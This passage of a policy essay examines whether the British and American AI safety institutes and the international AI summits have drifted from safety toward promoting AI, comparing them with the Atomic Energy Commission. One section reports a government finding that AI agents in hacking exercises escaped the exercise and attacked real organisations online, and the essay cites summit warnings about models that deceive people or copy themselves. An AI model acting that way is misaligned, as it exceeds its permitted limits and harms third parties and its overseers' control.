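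They also said that some of the evidence was weak. Many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments, and they noted that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* quotes the institute as "highly uncertain" about the pace. Even so, a body that had moved towards promoting AI would be unlikely to send the prime minister a letter like this, and a government that wanted only good news about AI would be unlikely to publish it.

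### Findings about particular companies

A better test of the institute's independence is whether it publishes results that a named company would rather keep private. In August 2026 it published some that were also embarrassing to the institute.

The AI Security Institute had been running exercises in which AI agents tried to solve hacking challenges. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its protections against misuse, took the other two. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI.

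The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on from July 25 to 28. The numbers are a poor guide to which model is more dangerous, because they depend partly on how many runs each model had. The report is still strong evidence of independence, because it named Anthropic as the source of most of the trouble even though the government had a growth agreement with the company.

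The results on OpenAI's strongest models are more ambiguous. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on December 1, 2026 published findings on Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network that the institute took five months to design, build and secure. Both models broke through it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours with no human help. The network had no human defenders, and the institute had removed the usual safeguards, so the result does not show that an ordinary customer could do the same to a well-guarded company. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thought the models could probably do more than the test had shown.

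OpenAI may not have minded these findings much, since a company that sells capable models can tolerate a government report finding that its model is the most capable yet, even at something dangerous. The August report was harder on the companies because it described agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

In Munich, Kyle had said that the results of testing models from other countries would go to allies, not the public. The institute has nonetheless published a comparison of leading closed models with two Chinese ones that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found the Chinese models four to seven months behind at hacking. Its published work therefore covers the strengths and weaknesses of both American and Chinese systems, which the American office's no longer does.

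### What "security" leaves out

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, responded to the new name by warning about the UK institute's ties to defence. She welcomed the possibility that it might investigate the risks of military AI, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would do superficial checks and clear systems that were not ready. Models can leak sensitive training data and have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and she did not think these flaws were easy to patch. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

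The institute's links with the security services have grown since then. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. Nothing published suggests that the institute's checks are superficial, and the vulnerabilities it found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest the opposite. But the published record is weak evidence about Khlaaf's worry, because any checks on military systems would probably be secret.

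Other critics object to what the institute no longer covers. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the journalist Breese (2026) describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does, for example to mental health. The article is about legislation, but the institute's remit reflects the same choice. Testing whether a model can hack a company does not help someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system.

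The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, answered such complaints in advance when he said in 2025 that its focus had been on security "from the start". There is also a practical case for a narrow remit, because few governments have people who can test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, while lawyers and existing regulators can handle many cases of discrimination. But Kyle's version of this reply relied on his department to work on bias, and Burnham has since divided that department's functions among several others.

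The dangers still on the British list are the ones most likely to delay a frontier model, so these changes, like the narrowing of the American institute's work, do not show a drift toward promoting AI.

### Testing without a law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill.

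The institute's lack of a legal right to test models mattered in September 2026, when the White House held up its access to new American ones. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to some American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Narayan with reversing the decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. A British law would have given the institute a right to test, but it could not have forced the White House to let American companies comply. Such a law would probably have worked best by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

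Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence. At Labour's conference that autumn, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought he was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a lawsuit from the owners. The argument also does not address the institute's problem that the models it wants to test come from abroad.

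In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British protections, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The committee, whose MPs come from three parties, pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not oblige a company to report an incident, or to act when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does. It wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or prohibit a release. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable.

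Burnham did not take up the proposal when he spoke to senior MPs on November 30. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and said it would publish standards for other countries to discuss. According to Inc. Russia, the standards for industry will be voluntary.

The lack of a legal right to test may also push the institute towards promotion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that it can no longer count on early access and should take on other work as well. They suggest, among other things, that it help British firms that test AI systems to grow, by providing shared software and setting requirements for government contracts. They accept that ministers would have to widen its remit. Promoting testers would be much less worrying than promoting developers, but it would give the institute a commercial reason to want customers to trust the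 testers' certificates.

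## How did the international AI summits move from safety to innovation?

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute three days after an international AI summit ended in Paris. Britain had started these summits in 2023 so that governments could discuss the dangers of advanced AI. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, governments agreed on a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

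Summit declarations are not binding, and the summits have no testers of their own. But the declarations are useful evidence because they record which dangers governments were willing to name publicly and what they promised to do about them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, as participants. The participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about hacking, biotechnology, and systems that escape human control. They agreed to identify shared risks, base national policies on them, and support an international network of safety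 research.

The declaration also opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Innovation was on the agenda from the start, but most of the text was about danger.

A smaller group, which did not include China, went further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies on the second day and agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing. The other results UK Parliament records are the launch of the British institute and a "State of the Science" report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

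South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the summit's three texts. The leaders' declaration, from ten countries and the EU, called "safety, innovation, and inclusivity" interrelated goals. It thus gave innovation equal rank with safety eight months before President Trump returned to office.

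The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the most detailed account of AI's dangers in the series. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model that gives real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China did not sign any of the Seoul texts.

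Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish, before the French summit, how they would judge and limit severe risks from their models.

### Paris

France named its meeting of February 10 and 11, 2025, the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, but France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100. President Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI over the next few years and said France's nuclear plants could power it. The European Commission announced a €200 billion programme, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

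Vice President JD Vance made the change of subject explicit. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he began, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), adding that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He then made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the preferred partner of other countries.
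- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- The administration would pursue growth in AI that created jobs for workers.

Later in the speech he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", a line quoted in The Journal.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. That is a reasonable worry about licensing rules that only a large company can afford to follow, but a weaker objection to the Bletchley and Seoul agreements, which placed the greatest demands on governments and the companies building the largest models.

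He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department made resisting burdensome foreign regulation one of the US institute's tasks.

*Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025) reported that the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". European leaders were also promoting AI in Paris, though less bluntly. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen both promised less bureaucracy. Macron added that people would reject AI as unreliable unless some rules gave them reason to trust it.

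### Who refused to sign in Paris

About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, signed the Paris statement. It sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, fair labour markets and environmental sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories started a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one short paragraph about trust and safety, but the statement contains nothing about the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to France.

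The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. The US government gave no official reasons, according to Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This explains the US refusal better than Vance's complaint about regulation, because the statement imposed no rules.

A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with, and that the prime minister's office denied following Washington's lead. If the British explanation was sincere, the government refused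 to sign because it thought the statement was too weak on security. The institute's new name, announced that same week, fits that explanation, but it would also fit a wish to please the Americans.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had urged countries not to sign because it thought the statement vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Business groups were happier, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety.

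### New Delhi

In Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for shared standards that would "address risks and build trust". A year later he hosted the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including affordable computing resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including under the theme "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared online collection of testing tools and benchmarks.

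The list of endorsers has grown from 88 to 92 and includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia. American officials had less to object to than in Paris. The New Delhi text stresses respect for national sovereignty and, unlike the Paris statement, does not mention human rights or gender equality.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had brought more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

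The table counts every use of "risk" in the five main texts, including compounds such as "risk-based".

| Text | Signatories | Uses of "risk" | Gravest danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 18 | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | 4 | None in particular |
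| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | 22 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | 1 | Harm to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92, including the US, UK and China | 0 | None |

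A word count is a crude measure, and the texts differ in length, but it places the main change between Seoul and Paris. In those nine months, the American presidency changed hands and France took over as host. CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris. That was a slight overstatement, but it describes the New Delhi documents well.

Switzerland has said it will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. After the Paris summit, however, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the series so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments, such as those at the UN.

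### The network of institutes

The Seoul leaders also annexed a statement of intent on AI safety science, declaring a shared ambition to build an international network. techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, from the British technology trade body, describes the network's goal as a common understanding of AI safety, with shared standards and testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were nine countries and the EU. Kenya joined, but Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not.

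The members have run three joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the scores. The second checked whether models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. These tests improved the members' methods, but they did not give governments a joint judgement on whether a new model was safe to release.

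In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new title arguably describes the joint tests better than the old one, since they were mostly about measurement, and it contains nothing about growth or adoption. The change by itself is therefore weak evidence of a turn to promotion.

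The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention this network. It does mention a different group with a similar name, the "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is meant to speed up the adoption of AI in research.

### Promotion, or a wider agenda?

The summits never oversaw anyone, so the idea of promotional drift fits them only loosely, but critics have good grounds for calling the change in their purpose promotional. France used its summit to attract investors. The ministers' plan for thresholds lapsed without explanation, and the vice president of the United States, which has the leading AI companies, said he had not come to talk about safety. CSIS found that companies that had kept their Seoul promises used the Paris summit to show off new products instead of their safety plans.

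The other interpretation is that the early summits reflected the worries of a few rich countries. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A country with no AI developer and an unreliable electricity supply can do little to stop a model in California from escaping its operators, but it can bargain for cheaper computing power and for models that work in its own languages. In a speech, the UN secretary-general warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credits France with including poorer countries, but calls for them to have proportional representation and more commitments of their own.

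There is some evidence that governments put building AI capacity ahead of safety. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global meeting on AI governance in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Calling this priority promotion would be unfair to a government that wants its hospitals to be able to afford the technology.

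But governments could address access to AI without neglecting severe risks. The Seoul ministers covered both in one statement, which India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed. Poorer countries are also exposed to hacking tools and engineered diseases that start elsewhere, and they often have weaker defences.

The growing number of signatories explains part of the loss, because a text that 92 governments and organisations can accept tends to be vague. It can't explain all of it, since the UN kept "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of four themes for a meeting of all 193 member states. For Paris, promotion of AI by the host and the leading AI power seems the better explanation. In New Delhi, concern about access was more prominent, alongside an obvious interest in investment.

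### Safety work beside the summits

Leaders talked less about danger, but scientists and officials kept working on it. Bengio's group published an interim report in time for the Seoul summit, then the first full International AI Safety Report, with over a hundred contributors, a week before Paris. A second followed in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes, though it works differently from the British and American ones.

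Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published safety plans. But the commitments were voluntary, and after Paris the summits no longer gave companies a deadline or an audience for their plans. Something similar happened to a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies had drawn up and the Seoul leaders had supported. Officials updated its reporting system in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

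The UN has taken over part of the discussion. The United States stayed away when the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025). The United States did send a White House adviser to the first full session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

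The UN's scientific panel also presented its first report at the session. Its 40 members come from every region, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. As Tanner and colleagues note, the panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

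The United States and China have also each been building separate groups. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to base in Shanghai.

The two governments also agreed to talk directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

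## How well does the Atomic Energy Commission compare with the AI institutes?

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history but seldom discuss the AEC's conflict between promotion and safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Much of this literature concerns the race to build the bomb, strategy between rival powers, and international treaties and agencies. Newer studies consider the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models for domestic safety regulation. Hatz reports no study of how the AEC's duty to promote reactors affected its safety decisions.

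The closest academic comparison involves the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than the AEC. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) consider what AI governance could learn from the IAEA's mission both to promote and to control nuclear technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI had named the agency as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). But the IAEA's two jobs support each other in a way that the AEC's did not. Governments accept its inspectors partly because they get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. A national regulator doesn't need that trade, because it can order companies to comply.

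Two essays draw opposite lessons for AI from the AEC. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, The National Interest, 2025) presents the 1954 Act as a model because it put commercial nuclear power under one federal regulator and encouraged companies to build. An essay in The Spectator Australia treats the AEC as a warning against putting a whole technology under one agency, and favors regulating AI industry by industry, as governments do with electricity. The first essay credits the 1954 framework with developing nuclear technology safely, but the AEC withheld the accident estimate and ran the cooling tests late under that framework.

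### Five routes in three bodies

A wish to promote a technology can influence an organization's safety work through its purpose, budget, leaders, publications and treatment of technical staff. The table compares the AEC and the two AI institutes on these five points.

| Route | AEC, 1954–74 | US institute, 2023–26 | UK institute, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The law told it to promote nuclear power and protect the public | Safety at first; since 2025 also resisting foreign regulation, and since 2026 spreading AI | Evidence on serious risks; no promotional task |
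| Budget | It moved money from research on ordinary reactors to the breeder | Small, with no known transfer to promotion | Six to eight times the American budget |
| Leaders | Presidents chose believers in nuclear power | The White House removed one director after four days; no permanent director since July 2026 | An interim director from the intelligence services |
| Publication | It hid the 1965 accident estimate | Officials halted model assessments in June 2026, with exceptions | It publishes embarrassing results about named companies |
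| Overruling technical staff | Commissioners approved the Fermi reactor despite their experts' doubts | Officials made major decisions with little use of its tests | No known case |

The AEC and the American institute both had official instructions to promote the technology they oversaw, and the British institute has none. The American institute originally planned to promote the adoption of its own guidelines and safety measures, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. By March 2026, the first focus area on NIST's list was the adoption of AI itself.

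All three groups of testers have worked for superiors who were also responsible for growth. The AEC's regulators answered to commissioners whom Congress expected to build an industry. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* lists identifying security risks and promoting AI exports among that department's jobs under the AI Action Plan. The British institute belonged to the ministry that made a growth agreement with Anthropic, and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which wants public services to use more AI. In each case, the same superior has to decide what happens when a test result would hurt sales. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a sponsor of the 1974 bill, objected to having one agency both develop and regulate nuclear power. The Hill quotes him as saying it was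 "clearly not in the public interest to continue this special relationship".

Budgets give the comparison little support, because nobody has documented a transfer from testing to promotion at either AI institute.

Control over leaders has mattered more in Washington in 2026 than it did at the AEC, where Harold Price ran regulation throughout the 1960s. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that three of the US institute's senior officials were to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier. Kratsios's office had been planning discussions with the institute about what holds back the adoption of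 AI, while Cairncross wanted security to count for more in model testing. The move therefore puts the testers under one official with an interest in promoting AI and another with a reason to test it strictly.

A White House official said the move would fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is believable, given how little the institute had affected decisions that summer. The British institute is also close to the head of government, but it has kept publishing. According to Transformer, Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

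### Publication and the bypassed experts

The AEC and the American institute are most alike in what they withheld, though the reasons differed. In 1965 the AEC withheld accident figures because its officials feared that opponents of nuclear plants would quote them. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that officials worried about security, including Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over testing.

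The nuclear industry's trade association wanted the accident estimate kept quiet, whereas OpenAI wanted the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may still prefer to keep its own test results confidential, but it was not trying to get rid of the testers.

Security does not explain everything the institute has published. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. That is useful to anyone choosing a model. But in NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".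 The release used a safety test to advertise American industry, even if every number in the test was right.

The halt in June 2026 had exceptions. In July, the American and British institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST published the preliminary finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this finding in a letter to Lutnick in August. He also complained that the American institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to publish under the AI Action Plan.

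A wish to promote American AI does not easily explain that omission, because the missing findings would have made American models look better. Promotion can explain the DeepSeek press release, but secrecy or disorganisation probably explains more of what happened after June 2026.

The last similarity is in how officials treat technical staff. The AEC's commissioners overruled their experts by signing a permit, and a dissenting commissioner could tell Congress about it. American officials in 2026 mostly bypassed their institute. The Wall Street Journal article also reports that a national security memo that June named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention the institute. Bypassing experts is less dramatic than rejecting their advice, but it can leave no record of what they would have said. British ministers are not known to have set aside any finding by their institute.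 This is only weak evidence in its favour, because ministers have no power to stop a release and so rarely have to choose between the institute's findings and a company's wishes.

### Where the cases differ

The AEC could refuse to license a reactor, whereas the AI institutes have no power to block a model. An American proposal to make testing before release compulsory would not change this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the AI institute still could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. An unfinished AEC review kept a reactor from starting, but under this proposal anyone who wanted quick releases could get them by keeping the testers short of staff.

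A promotional institute can therefore do less direct harm than a promotional licensing agency, because it does not approve models. Its bias could still affect what other people know, and perhaps falsely reassure them. It is also easier to ignore than the AEC, whose review a utility could not have replaced with one it paid for. Under the White House Accord, companies will hire their own outside auditors, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then play.

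The AEC also developed the technology it regulated. It subsidised reactor designs, ran laboratories that worked on them and owned the fuel, so its regulators were judging decades of their own agency's work. Neither institute builds frontier models, so although their governments want AI companies to do well, their officials don't have to admit failures in their own designs.

The third difference is legal, in that only Congress could change the AEC's duties, but a minister can change either institute's. By May 2026 the American institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with companies to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

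A minister can change an AI institute's purpose in a day, for better or worse. A later commerce secretary could drop the promotional task with another statement, while critics of the AEC waited eighteen years after John Palfrey's 1956 warning for Congress to act. But the AEC's critics knew what its statute required and could cite it in court, whereas the institutes' critics have no such statute.

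The direction of change also differs. "Promotional drift" describes the American institute, which began with a safety purpose. It doesn't describe the AEC, which had both to promote and to oversee atomic energy from 1954, or the British institute, at least so far.

The American institute also started with people whom the government had hired to study the dangers of AI, and some of them are still there, whereas the AEC's regulatory staff grew up inside an agency devoted to development. The institute's staff therefore have a better chance of resisting pressure to promote the technology, though they can't do much if their superiors control what they publish.

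### Objections

The objection that "drift" treats a policy choice as a malfunction has some force, because an elected government may openly decide to put innovation first. Lutnick announced the American institute's tasks in public, and Peter Kyle did the same for the British institute in a speech in Munich. "Redirection" would be a fairer word for what Lutnick did. But a decision's democratic authority does not determine its effect on safety. An elected Congress openly gave the AEC two jobs in 1954, and the conflict between them damaged the agency's decisions.

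The openness was also partial. Voters could judge the new name and tasks, but they learned of the instruction to stop publishing from unnamed officials. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". A government can more easily claim a mandate to promote AI than to withhold test results that voters have never seen.

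Defenders of the new names also say that a focus on security can lead to stricter rules than a focus on safety, and events in 2026 support them. The officials most willing to restrict models were Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. The same administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, which no one had done while the institute had "safety" in its name.

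Security officials are strict about the dangers they look for, mainly attacks by hostile states and criminals, but they tend to keep results secret. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the institute would probably share less with outside researchers if security agencies gained more control. The AEC was a weapons agency before it regulated reactors, and its habit of treating papers as internal made it easier to hide safety doubts. With results kept secret, outsiders might not notice if Cairncross's successor cared more about sales.

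The third objection, that an agency's name matters less than its output, is right. The AEC kept one name through its best and worst decisions, and the NRC kept its name in 2025 while the president changed its instructions. Judged by output, the British institute shows no turn to promotion, since it publishes as much as it did under its old name, including findings about its government's partners. The American institute's output does suggest such a turn, because it publishes its results unequally. The DeepSeek press release is better evidence of this than the institute's new name.

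The fourth objection, that promotion can fund safety work, is the most serious one for the comparison. The AEC funded the laboratories at Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Livermore, and the researchers who ran the cooling tests in Idaho. Most of the embarrassing evidence against the agency came from people it employed or funded. A poorly funded agency devoted only to safety might have had no such evidence to hide, because it would not have found any. The British institute is a similar case today, since it has grown large under governments that openly want economic growth from AI.

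The AEC's funding for safety tests was least secure when the results were most worrying. In 1971, most of the Idaho researchers on the supporting tests faced layoffs just as the results alarmed the agency. A government that funds tests to build public trust has a reason to pay for them while the results are reassuring. The British institute's published hacking results are a good sign, but a finding that forced ministers to give up a project they had promised would be a harder test.

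### What follows for the optimist

The AEC's record helps the argument that people can live with AI as they have lived with nuclear technology. For twenty years one agency both promoted and regulated reactors, and no American civilian reactor had a large release of radioactivity. Devanney goes further in *Conflict of interest yes please* and defends the dual role. He says the AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. He also points to France, where the safety regulator sat inside the Ministry of Industry in the 1970s.

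Japan had a similar arrangement until the Fukushima disaster, so the French example can't show that the arrangement is safe. The American record is also too short to show much. The country had 43 reactors in 1974, and even if all of them had run for the whole twenty years, that would be only 860 reactor-years without a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for the AEC's 1965 estimate, that record would rule out only a yearly risk above about one in 290 per reactor. At that rate, the 1,000 reactors the AEC expected by 2000 would have had three or four catastrophes a year.

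Nobody believed that the real risk was that high, and engineers had good reasons to think it far lower. But those reasons came from design and analysis, and the AEC was postponing the tests that would have checked them. Either good engineering or luck could have produced the clean record. Hatz notes a related problem with reasoning from this history, that there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it. The claim of a clean record also covers only civilian reactors, since fallout from the AEC's bomb tests did reach the public.

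The strongest part of the optimistic argument is that the system corrected itself, but the correction depended on things that the AI institutes mostly lack. The Calvert Cliffs court could act because the AEC was licensing a plant under a law that it had misread. Intervenors could question the agency's engineers because Congress had required public hearings. The institutes issue no licences, so there are no hearings to join, and courts would have few, if any, decisions to review.

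American politics may supply a substitute. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and have promised to investigate AI companies. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. That may slow a new law, but it also means no single committee is likely to shelter the institute or the industry as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sheltered the AEC.

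Outside experts are another possible source of correction. In November 2026 New York's governor launched a state programme in which university researchers will check AI companies' work. The programme can study only what the companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The Union of Concerned Scientists got further in 1972 because it had the AEC's internal memos.

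Corrections also have to come in time. About a year after the Fermi dispute, Congress made the AEC publish its experts' reports, and stricter cooling rules came three years after the Idaho tests. The UN's scientific panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become three to eight times longer in one year and at least 35 times longer in three, though the trend may well slow down. Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this problem, because reactors grew several times larger while the AEC was arguing about accidents.

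AI has the advantage that its failures have become visible early, in agents that broke into other companies' systems, whereas the AEC's critics were arguing mostly about an accident that had not happened. The institutes' early start is a weaker advantage, because safety was the American institute's only purpose for just about nineteen months before Lutnick added promotion.

Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 did not permanently separate promotion from oversight. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects to Trump's 2025 orders requiring the NRC to consult the departments of defence and energy about radiation limits. Both departments, it argues, have reasons to speed up the adoption of AI, which needs electricity.

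## What would keep promotion and oversight of AI apart?

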